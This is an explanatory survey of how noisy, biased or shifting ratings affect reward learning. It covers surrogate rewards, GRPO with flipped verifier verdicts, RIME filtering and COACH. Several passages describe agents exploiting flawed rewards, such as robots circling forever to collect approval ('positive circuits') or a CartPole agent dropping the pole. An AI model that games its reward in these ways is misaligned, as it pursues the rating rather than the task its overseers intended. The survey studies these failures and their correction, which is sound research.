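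In the experiments, an agent has 50 moves to collect three coins on an eight-by-eight grid and then reach a goal, while avoiding a dangerous square. Each move goes in the intended direction 91 per cent of the time. The agent learned a good policy within 6,000 episodes with both four and six rating levels. The features made this much easier because they directly encode which coins the agent has collected and how far it ended from the goal. With seven features and four levels, the algorithm has to learn 28 weights, whereas a neural network that predicts step rewards from a robot's joint positions has thousands.

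Elahi and colleagues then replaced a share of the scores with levels drawn at random. The more scores they replaced, the longer the agent took to learn. If the share is p, the average score of a trajectory on a four-level scale changes from R to

(1 − p)R + 1.5p

The best trajectory stays the best, but all differences shrink to 1 − p times their original size. Unlike the errors in the R4 test, these errors can turn the lowest score into the highest.

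### Ratings compared with other feedback

Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback from the same true reward and trained a reward model on each. The first four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations by an expert program, and corrections, in which the expert improves on a segment. In the fifth, descriptions, the simulated rater scores a cluster of similar states and actions. In the sixth, the rater compares two such clusters. Each data set contained 10,000 segments or clusters, compared with 1,000 or 2,000 ratings in the RbRL experiments.

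With error-free feedback, several types of feedback produced good agents, and the two types based on clusters usually did best. Metz and colleagues then added increasing amounts of noise and looked closely at two tasks, a running robot and a walking robot. In both tasks, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than the rewards learned from descriptions.

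Descriptions probably owe much of this to their scoring advantage, which is that a cluster's score is the average true reward of its steps, so the model never has to divide a total among 50 steps. These scores are easy to compute in a simulation, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they would be difficult to collect from people. It is also unclear whether people make equally large errors in every type of feedback, as the common noise scale implies.

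Moderate amounts of noise sometimes improved the agents' performance, especially with corrections, even though the reward model became less accurate. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise works like label smoothing because it mostly reverses the order of segments with similar returns, so the model learns mainly from clearer differences.

Averaging the reward models for all six types matched the best single type on the running robot but did no better than the average type on the walking robot.

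A reward model's correlation with the true reward also predicted the agent's performance poorly. Agents on a four-legged robot fell well short of the expert despite a high correlation, while agents on a humanoid robot came close to the expert with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true ones. Similarly, on the running task in the R4 experiments, PEBBLE's reward model ranked trajectories more like the true reward than R4's did, with agreement of 0.88 against 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the PEBBLE agent averaged 464 and the R4 agent 748.

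A low correlation can be harmless. For example, potential shaping changes the rewards of single steps without changing the best policy. A high correlation can mislead because it averages over behaviour that the researchers have already collected, while the agent seeks out whatever behaviour the model scores highest. A few large errors in the model's scores for that behaviour can outweigh many accurate predictions elsewhere.

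## Random errors: what they cost and how they can be corrected

When Elahi and colleagues replaced a share of their scores at random, all differences between trajectories shrank by the same factor. Random errors have the same effect on two-valued ratings, where the factor is J.

### An offset and a smaller signal

Let the true reward r be 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The rater gives a good outcome a 1 with probability 1 − e₊ and a bad outcome a 1 with probability e₋. These probabilities are also the average ratings in the two cases, and one formula covers both:

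average rating = e₋ + J × r, with J = 1 − e₊ − e₋

Suppose a rater misjudges 20 per cent of good outcomes and 10 per cent of bad ones, so that J = 0.7. Good outcomes then receive an average rating of 0.8 and bad ones 0.1. The errors add an offset of 0.1 and reduce the difference between good and bad from 1 to 0.7.

If each trajectory gets a single rating, the offset is the same for every policy, and J alone determines what the agent learns. When J is positive, better policies get higher average ratings. When J is zero, all policies get the same average. When J is negative, the worst policy gets the highest average, and the agent will learn the opposite of what it should unless the experimenter knows that J is negative and swaps the two ratings.

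The offset matters when the rater judges every step and the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose only the step through the door counts as good and the episode ends there. With the same rater and a discount factor of 0.9, a robot standing at the door can expect a rating of 0.8 for going through. If it wanders the room forever, it collects an average of 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1, so purely random errors make staying in the room the better choice even though J is high.

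### The price in samples

Even when J is positive and the offset does no harm, rating errors shrink the difference between routes, so it takes more ratings to detect. Suppose one route succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. With perfect ratings, the robot needs about 196 attempts at each route before the difference in average ratings is twice its standard error. With the flawed rater, the average ratings are 0.52 and 0.45, and the robot needs about 406.

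The ratio is close to 1/J², or 2.04. Halving a difference while the scatter stays the same quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it, so the number needed rises steeply as the rater gets worse. It is about 1.2 times the original number at J = 0.9, 4 times at J = 0.5 and 25 times at J = 0.2. Noise reduced the translation system's gains for the same reason, although it hardly changed the average rating.

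Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that make a series of decisions. Q-learning estimates the long-run return of each action, and in the version they analyse, the agent can sample any action in any state. With the correction for errors described below, the number of samples that guarantees a nearly optimal policy grows by a factor of at most 1/J², up to a constant. This is an upper bound, so an agent may need fewer samples.

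### Surrogate rewards

An experimenter who knows the error rates can solve the formula for r. Wang and colleagues replace each rating with a surrogate reward, which is right on average:

surrogate reward = (rating − e₋) / J

For the rater above, a rating of 1 becomes (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.286, and a rating of 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. A good outcome gets 1.286 80 per cent of the time and −0.143 the other 20 per cent, which averages 1. A bad outcome gets 1.286 only 10 per cent of the time and −0.143 the other 90 per cent, which averages 0. The robot at the door now receives an average reward of 1 for going through and 0 for wandering.

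For more than two levels, the same idea requires inverting the confusion matrix. The matrix has no inverse if the rater's errors make two levels indistinguishable, as when rounding gives both the same rating.

The correction removes the bias but does not recover lost information. Dividing by J magnifies the noise as much as the signal, so the agent still needs the extra samples. It also makes individual rewards more variable. As J approaches zero, these rewards grow without limit, and a few ratings can dominate training by chance. To limit this, Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the surrogate reward with the original rating, which reduces variance but reintroduces some bias.

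One of their tests, in CartPole, shows the offset problem. The agent earns +1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200 steps, and the noise turns some of these rewards into −1. If more than half of them flip, the average reward per step is negative and the agent maximizes its total reward by dropping the pole quickly, even though J is still positive. At a noise rate of 0.7, a deep Q-learning agent scored 12 with the noisy rewards and 195 with surrogate rewards. In another CartPole test, averaging recent rewards without correcting them generally failed to produce the best policy, because averaging reduces scatter but doesn't remove the offset.

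Usually nobody knows the error rates, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated ratings. The agent records all the rewards it has received for each action in each state, treats the most common one as the true reward and counts how often the others occur. This requires repeated visits and a true reward that is always the same for a given state and action. The method cannot distinguish a perfect rater judging a step that succeeds 70 per cent of the time from a rater who is wrong 30 per cent of the time judging a step that always succeeds.

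In five Atari games, the agent sees only images and rarely encounters the same one twice, so Wang and colleagues treated neighbouring frames as the same state. Surrogate rewards based on estimated error rates raised scores by an average of 85 per cent over noisy rewards at a noise rate of 0.1, and by 81 per cent at 0.3. But they sometimes lowered the score, as in Seaquest, where it fell from 409 to 262 at a noise rate of 0.3. Each result comes from only three training runs.

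### Random flips in language-model training

Since 2025, researchers have tested the effect of J on language models trained with automatic checkers. A checker runs a program that the model has written, or checks the model's answer to a math problem against a known solution, and gives a 1 or a 0. Although these checkers do not imitate people, experiments with them are useful evidence here because the checkers rate whole trajectories on a two-valued scale, and because an experimenter with an accurate checker can flip its ratings at any chosen rate.

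Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average rating from each rating and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The average serves as the baseline, so no critic is needed. Subtracting the average also removes the offset e₋.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J then does to learning. Let x be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are correct. The share that the checker approves is q = e₋ + Jx, and the ratings have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO's rescaling, correct answers score higher than wrong ones by an average of

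J / σ

If the model has one correct and one wrong way of answering, x changes at the rate

η × (J / σ) × x²(1 − x)²

where η is the step size. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the model gets better or worse. The model also learns nothing about a prompt that it never answers correctly, since x = 0 makes the rate zero.

The formula implies that noise does the most damage on hard prompts. With the rater from the earlier example, a prompt that the model solves half the time has a score difference of 1.4, compared with 2 under perfect ratings. For a prompt that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, the difference is 2.3 instead of 10. Out of 1,000 answers to such a prompt, the rater approves 8 of the 10 correct ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so most of the answers it approves are wrong.

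Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran every program against unit tests, which check its output on selected inputs, and then reversed some of the verdicts at random. They did five runs of 1,410 updates for each setting. The table shows the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Problems solved |
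|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly complete for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suspect that the model began writing answers that exceeded the length limit and automatically received a 0, which would have lowered J further.

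At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones because it leaves a smaller score difference between the two. On a problem that the model solves 13 per cent of the time, the formula gives a difference of about 1.5 if all the errors are rejections of correct programs and 0.7 if they are all acceptances of wrong ones. The two cases are closer with groups of only eight answers, but accepting wrong programs still leaves the smaller difference.

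According to the theory, the model reaches the same final accuracy for any positive J but takes longer when J is smaller. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly 1/J times as many updates, or twice as many at J = 0.5. Their equations suggest a larger slowdown late in training if the checker rejects some correct answers. The share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of updates, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many updates instead of about three times as many. The experiment was too short to show whether noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy.

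### Why reported losses differ so much

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checker errors. Some found that random flips do almost no harm, while others found that they ruin training. One experiment in the survey reversed the ratings of 40 per cent of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still went from solving 5 per cent of a set of mathematical problems to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent without noise. In another study, the loss from random flips ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points.

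A fixed training budget accounts for some of the difference. If noise mainly slows learning, the measured loss of performance depends on when training stops. After 1,410 updates, the model trained by Rad and colleagues had made 73 per cent of the noise-free gain at J = 0.7, and 23 or 40 per cent at J = 0.3. Longer training could have narrowed these gaps.

Many researchers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting policy, to keep it from forgetting what it already does well. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the current policy differs from the starting one. Training stops improving the model when the penalty for moving further offsets the gain in ratings. Noise weakens the effect of the ratings, so the model stops improving closer to its starting policy, and more training does not help.

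El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the final accuracy is strictly lower under noise in an idealised version of this set-up. If x₀ is the starting accuracy and β the weight of the penalty, each round of training changes the accuracy from x to

1 / (1 + ((1 − x₀) / x₀) × exp(−J / (βσ)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings at accuracy x. The table applies this formula repeatedly to a model that starts at 20 per cent, using the rater with J = 0.7.

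| Penalty weight β | Final accuracy, perfect ratings | Final accuracy, J = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 51% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The two theories are therefore compatible. Noise has a negligible effect on final accuracy when the penalty is weak, and it only slows training when there is no penalty, as in the experiment by Rad and colleagues.

The losses of up to 30.7 points come from experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that combined a fixed budget with a penalty and left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one batch of ratings can change the probability of an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring clipping in a short test raised the result under noise by about 6 points, so some of the loss was due to the training set-up.

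The effect of errors also depends on which ratings are wrong together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, where the rating is the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for whole groups of answers. This reverses the sign of every score in an affected group, so at a flip rate f the average score is the correct score multiplied by 1 − 2f, which again equals J.

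With correct ratings, the model's average score on 90 new problems was 89.0 out of 100 late in training. The score stayed within 1 point of that at flip rates up to 20 per cent, was 2 points lower at 30 per cent, and dropped substantially at 40 per cent. The small losses are uncertain. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

At the same error rate, reversing ratings individually lowered the best score more than reversing them in groups. With 10 per cent of the results reversed, the best score was about 0.89 when the errors affected a whole group together, 0.864 when they affected each program separately and 0.854 when they affected each test result separately. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

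The rescaling in GRPO may explain this. If all eight programs in a group are correct, their ratings are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The same is true if all eight ratings are reversed. But if only one is reversed, that program gets a score of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct program. Such pushes cancel out over many groups but make the updates noisier. If each rating has an independent 10 per cent chance of being reversed, 57 per cent of all-correct groups contain at least one error, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

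Two features of the set-up by Plesner and colleagues also reduced the effect of noise. Training repeated each problem many times with freshly drawn errors, so the errors could average out. Answers without a properly marked block of code always received a penalty of 0.25, regardless of the noise, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

Finally, the results depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the questions had reversed ratings, although J was still 0.4. By contrast, Plesner and colleagues cite work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even on incorrect rewards, so a good result from a Qwen model under heavy noise does not prove that it learned from the ratings.

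### Correcting the updates

Surrogate rewards have no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 1.286 and −0.143 the same scores as rewards of 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points this out and inserts its corrections after the step where this rescaling would normally happen.

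Their backward correction multiplies the update for each answer by its surrogate reward. Their forward correction uses a weight of e₊ for an approved answer and e₊ − 1 for a rejected one. With e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. These averages differ by J, so the average update points in the right direction. The forward correction does not divide by J, and the experimenter needs to know only e₊, the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers.

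Cai and colleagues first tested both corrections at these error rates on six sets of mathematical problems. Both beat uncorrected training and came close to training on perfect ratings. The researchers also gave the corrections wrong error rates. Overestimating the rates hurt the backward correction because it makes the divisor too small. At estimates of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the two surrogate values move apart, from 1.286 and −0.143 to 1.6 and −0.4. The forward correction was hardly affected.

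They then turned to the natural errors of a rule-based checker, which mostly rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 where it expects 1/3. They estimated e₊ during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. If the checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 40, and the language model overturns 3 of 10 rejections, about 12 of the 40 were probably correct. The checker has then rejected about 12 of 72 correct answers, so the estimate of e₊ is 17 per cent. With this estimate, the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker in four models. Giving credit for the overturned rejections without correcting the updates did worse than the uncorrected checker in three of the four.

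It is less clear why the corrections work. The forward weight is the rating minus a fixed baseline, 1 − e₊. The backward correction also only shifts and scales the ratings. Without a penalty or rescaling, updates from uncorrected ratings already point in the right direction on average. Both corrections also replace GRPO's usual rescaling, and the comparison with uncorrected training does not separate the effect of this replacement from the effect of correcting the ratings.

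In another test that adds to this doubt, Cai and colleagues made the checker reject 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others, and accept 20 per cent of wrong answers. Training without correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, although J was positive for every format. The corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent. A correction that uses one error rate for all answers cannot remove a bias against certain formats, so much of the benefit probably came from something else, such as the different scaling.

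Dividing by J has a clearer purpose when training penalizes the agent for moving away from its starting policy, because it restores the strength of the ratings relative to that penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate the error rates and use them to correct the updates. With existing reward models as raters, they report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming, though the average gain is lower.

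### Predicting the reward behind a rating

A surrogate reward depends only on the rating just received. If the robot has hit the chair 50 times and received a bad rating 45 times, the next good rating for hitting it is probably a mistake, but it produces the same surrogate reward as any other good rating. A neural network can use the earlier ratings and those of similar steps.

Chen and colleagues train such a network, called a distributional reward critic. It divides the reward range into intervals and predicts how likely the received reward is to fall in each, given the state, the action and the next state. It then treats the most probable interval as the true one and shifts the received reward by the distance between that interval and the one it fell in. In the earlier example, the noise moved a reward of 0.62 down two intervals, to 0.22. If the critic gives the highest probability to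 the original interval, it adds the two interval widths back and recovers 0.62 exactly.

The method tolerates a high error rate as long as the errors are spread across the wrong intervals. With six intervals and 70 per cent of the rewards moved at random, the correct interval still receives 30 per cent of them and each of the others receives 14 per cent. If all the errors landed in the same wrong interval, the critic would choose that one.

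The critic's training loss gives more weight to mistakes that are several intervals off. This helps early on, when good rewards are rare and an ordinary classifier tends to assign everything to the most common interval. On a simulated running robot, the weighting raised the average return from 852 to 2,127.

Chen and colleagues ran tests on four simulated robots with three settings for the number of intervals and four noise levels, and averaged 50 runs for each of the 48 combinations. Their method had the best return, or came within 5 per cent of it, in 44 combinations, compared with 11 for the best competing method. A version that has to estimate the number of intervals and the reward range also did so in 44.

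On two of the four robots, surrogate rewards based on the true confusion matrix did worse than no correction. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because surrogate rewards ignore the state and action, and partly because the scale of the rewards was unsuitable for those tasks. All these tests used a noisy reward at every step. If a rating covered a whole trajectory, the critic would also have to divide it among the steps.

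### Filtering suspected errors

Correcting the average leaves the wrong ratings in the data, whereas a filter is meant to find and remove them. RIME, the best-known example for robots, filters preferences, but the principle also applies to ratings.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, build on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Early in training, an answer that strongly contradicts the reward model is therefore suspicious. RIME measures the contradiction by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the teacher's answer. It sorts the answers with two thresholds:

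- Below the lower threshold, RIME keeps the answer.
- Between the two thresholds, it leaves the answer out of that round of training.
- Above the upper threshold, it reverses the answer and trains on the result.

Suppose the lower threshold is 3. If the reward model gives a 99 per cent probability that the detour is better than the run through the chair, but the teacher prefers the run, the loss is 4.6 and RIME drops the answer. RIME reverses an answer only if the loss exceeds the upper threshold of 6.9, which means the model gives that answer a probability below one in a thousand. The lower threshold adapts to recent losses and lets more answers through at first, because the agent keeps producing new behaviour that the model has not yet learned to rate.

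A filter based on an untrained reward model would throw out good answers, and the model would then learn from what was left. RIME therefore starts by training the reward model to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The agent uses this bonus to explore before it receives any preferences.

The table shows average results with 30 per cent of the answers reversed at random. The simple filter drops the answers with the highest loss, gradually increasing the share it drops to as much as 30 per cent of all answers.

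| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with label smoothing | PEBBLE with a simple filter | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 431 | 425 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped, return | 125 | 117 | 295 | 301 |
| Button press, success | 22% | 28% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammer, success | 9% | 4% | 38% | 59% |

Filtering helped on all four tasks. Label smoothing did little, as Lee and colleagues had found at a lower error rate. The simple filter performed nearly as well as RIME on two tasks, though its limit of 30 per cent happened to match the true error rate. Results varied widely between runs.

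Even with filtering, noise increases the number of answers needed to train an agent well. At an error rate of 30 per cent, RIME's return on Walker rose from 493 with 500 answers to 741 with 1,000. Its success rate at pressing the button rose from 39 per cent with 10,000 answers to 80 per cent with 20,000.

In a small test, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 answers to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, although some of these disagreements may reflect a different idea of a good backflip. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

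The filter works only if wrong answers are unlikely according to the reward model. Random errors usually are, because they contradict the many correct answers about similar behaviour. But Li and colleagues found that when errors depended on features of the behaviour, algorithms with no filter outperformed RIME in most settings.

The thresholds help explain why RIME did so badly when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model could barely separate. If the model gives each segment a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, either answer has a loss of 0.69, far below the lower threshold in the example, so the filter keeps the wrong answers along with the right ones.

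Consistent errors can even make the filter treat correct answers as errors. Suppose a teacher usually misjudges movements with large joint forces. The reward model learns this as a general pattern, so the wrong answers have a low loss. The teacher's occasional correct answers about such movements have a high loss, and the filter drops or reverses them.

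## Systematic errors: how biased ratings change what is best to do

Random errors cancel out over many ratings, but systematic errors recur whenever their cause is present. If a rater scores every collision 2 points too high, the average of a million collision ratings is also 2 points too high. More ratings reduce the uncertainty in the agent's estimate but don't correct this error.

Biased ratings do no harm as long as the best policy stays the best. But a bias that looks harmless can change which policy is best, even when the agent doesn't influence the rater.

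### A small bonus for every step

Suppose a friendly rater adds 0.1 to the true reward of every step. Finishing the task earns 5 and ends the run, and every other step is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that can finish on its next step gets 5.1 for doing so. If it drives in circles forever instead, it gets

0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Circling now looks almost twice as good as finishing, although its true return is 0. Any bonus above about 0.05 per step would make circling look better than finishing. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless circling would be worth only 1, and the robot would finish.

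Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found this problem in feedback from people and called it "positive circuits". It arises because people tend to approve more often than they disapprove. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a car out of a valley, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total. Eight of the Tetris trainers did so even though their agents could not clear ten lines per game. If a loop earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth 50 at a discount factor of 0.99.

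To test the effects of such feedback, researchers modelled the feedback of 19 people who had trained an agent on the car task, then had a new agent maximise the approval that each model predicted. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The agents earned more predicted approval than agents that considered only the next step, but they failed to reach the top of the hill. However, the original trainers had taught an agent that considered only immediate approval, and they might have responded differently to one that looked ahead.

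A further experiment avoided this mismatch by having people train agents in a grid of 30 squares with the same discount factor the researchers were testing. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded also created such a loop.

Whether subtracting a baseline helps depends on what is subtracted and on whether the task ends. The state-value baseline from the translation experiment leaves the average update unchanged, so the robot still learns to circle. Subtracting exactly 0.1 from every rating would solve the problem, but the experimenter would have to know the size of the bonus.

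*Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting the average reward in tasks that never end. Every policy in these tasks collects the bonus at every step, so the bonus adds 10 to the value of each policy without changing which is best. The offset still slows learning, because the agent has to learn this large shared amount before it can distinguish small differences between states. When all rewards shift by a constant, standard methods perform much worse, while methods that subtract the average are unaffected. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that subtracting the average raised the reward per step on simulated robots by averages of 9 to 158 per cent.

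Subtracting the average rating can overcorrect in a task that ends. Suppose the robot reaches a door worth 5 in ten steps, so its average rating is 0.6 with the bonus. After subtraction, each of the nine ordinary steps is rated −0.5 and the step through the door is rated 4.5, for an undiscounted total of 0. A different exit, worth 3 and two steps away, totals 2, so the robot would choose it even though the door is worth more.

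Knox and Stone instead made the grid task continue indefinitely by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal. Reaching the goal then no longer cut off future approval, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 learned the task well. When they later blocked the shortest path, 9 of the 19 successful agents still found the goal without new feedback.

This worked because the agent could keep recalculating the value of every square. In a larger task, it would have to concentrate on states near its current position. Knox and Stone simulated this limitation, and the median number of steps before an agent first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that positive feedback raised the values of nearby squares while distant ones stayed at their initial value of 0, so the agent tended to stay where it was.

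### A harsh rater and a gamble

A harsh rater who squares every score (the skew described earlier, with ρ = 2) never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Suppose the robot can take a safe route with a quality of 0.5, or a risky route whose quality is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.

| Route | True average | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Risky: 0.9 or 0 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

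The robot learns to gamble because squaring reduces 0.5 by half but 0.9 by only a tenth. Any ρ above about 1.18 reverses the choice. A generous rater causes the opposite mistake. With ρ = 0.5, a guaranteed 0.4 is rated 0.63 and the gamble averages 0.47, so the robot would choose the guaranteed 0.4 even though the gamble is truly better.

The same reversal can happen without randomness if the rater scores each step. Two steps worth 0.5 each have a true total of 1, while a step worth 0.9 followed by one worth 0 has a true total of 0.9. When the scores are squared, the totals become 0.5 and 0.81, so the second pair ranks higher.

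This helps explain why skew did little damage to the translation system. The same words always produce the same sentence, and the rater scores only the finished sentence, so the best translation still gets the highest rating. For a robot whose actions have uncertain results, how far apart the scores are matters as well as their order.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't help here because it lowers both averages equally. An experimenter who knows that ρ is 2 can undo the skew by taking the square root of each rating, provided the ratings contain no noise. The square roots must be taken before averaging, because the square root of the average rating, 0.405, is 0.64, while the true average is 0.45. R4 learns only from the order of ratings, so the skew doesn't affect it when each trajectory gets a single rating. But the order of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 does not determine whether a certain 0.5 is better than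 an even chance of 0.9 or 0.

### The same step, rated differently

The friendly and harsh raters apply the same rule every time. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people do too. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

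The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three kinds of behaviour. Participants then watched three runs. In the first two, the dog behaved as described, but in the third every kind of dog took the "alright" route. The table shows how participants rated the first step of that run.

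| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most people who had seen worse behaviour praised the step, while most of the others criticised the same step in the same place. An agent that treats these ratings as rewards would learn that the step is good or bad depending on when it took the step. Asking more people would not help if they had all seen the same history.

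Fatigue could explain why feedback becomes rarer over a long session, but not why the sign of a rating changed in a session of only three runs.

### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest interpreting such feedback as an advantage, Q − V, or the expected return after an action minus the expected return under the current policy. Suppose the expected return is 2 for pushing through the chair, 5 for squeezing past it and 8 for walking round it. If the robot nearly always pushes through, V is about 2, and the rating for squeezing past should be +3. Once the robot has learned to walk round, V is about 8, and the rating for squeezing past should be −3. The rating for walking round starts at +6 and falls towards 0 as the robot learns to do it. A rater who follows this rule will praise an imperfect action while it improves on the robot's usual behaviour, criticise it later, and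 gradually stop commenting on good behaviour.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the rating f directly into the policy update:

change in the parameters = α f ∇log P(a | s)

This is the same kind of update as in the translation system, with α as the step size. But it doesn't need a critic to subtract V from the rating, because the person has in effect already subtracted it.

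The update points in the right direction on average if f equals Q minus any number that does not depend on the action. The friendly rater's bonus of 0.1 is such a number, so it averages out. The basic version of COACH does not add up future feedback, so the robot gains nothing by circling.

COACH uses an eligibility trace to spread delayed feedback over earlier actions. An action's share of the feedback shrinks by a factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1, with each step further back. Each action is in effect credited with later ratings at a discount factor of λ, so part of the loop problem returns. At λ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 per step that never ended would be worth 1.

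MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER by simulating three kinds of feedback in a small grid. The goal was worth 5 and each forbidden square −1. They ran each combination 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| +1 for every correct move, plus the goal and penalties | Failed because of loops | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
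| Advantage over the current policy | Still failing after 100 episodes in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Best |

Q-learning failed when every correct move earned 1 because stepping forward and back was worth more than reaching the goal. Stepping forward and back earns 1 every second step, which is worth about 50 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. The shortest permitted route to the goal takes nine steps and is worth about 13 at most. If every wrong move had earned −1, stepping forward and back would have gained nothing.

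*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compares a later version of COACH with the same two methods, Q-learning and TAMER, in a ten-by-ten grid. COACH and Q-learning did well with reward, policy and advantage feedback, while TAMER had trouble with reward and advantage feedback. How badly Q-learning fails therefore depends on the details of the task and the feedback. The 2017 comparison also computed its simulated advantages from the learner's exact policy, which a person can only guess at by watching.

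MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget what it had learned. In one test with TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, and later a single reward for doing the same thing. The robot then drove off, because TAMER had learned to predict a large reward and the single one lowered its prediction for staying below its prediction for moving forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more probable. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the test does not show how well COACH works with people who don't know the algorithm.

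The dog experiment only partly supports the advantage interpretation. When the dog had always taken the "alright" route, its next step was no better or worse than its current behaviour, so the advantage was 0. The mean rating, however, was −18.3. Participants seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the best possible behaviour as well as with its past behaviour.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study raters who judge behaviour only by how it compares with the best possible behaviour. Suppose every step has a reward of −1. A clip of two steps towards the door and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, but the second leaves the robot four steps further from the door. A rater who adds up rewards has no reason to prefer either clip, while one who compares each clip with the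 best possible behaviour prefers the steps towards the door. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that this comparison fits human preferences better than summed rewards do.

An algorithm that assumes summed rewards will then learn something close to the optimal advantage and treat it as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this would be harmless if the learned values were exact. The best action in every state would have a value of 0 and every other action would have a negative value, so no loop could have a positive total. But learned values contain errors. If they were all 0.1 too high, circling would again be worth 10, and comparing clips of equal length would not reveal the error. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, because adding the same amount to every value does not change which action has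 the highest.

### Shifting standards and different raters

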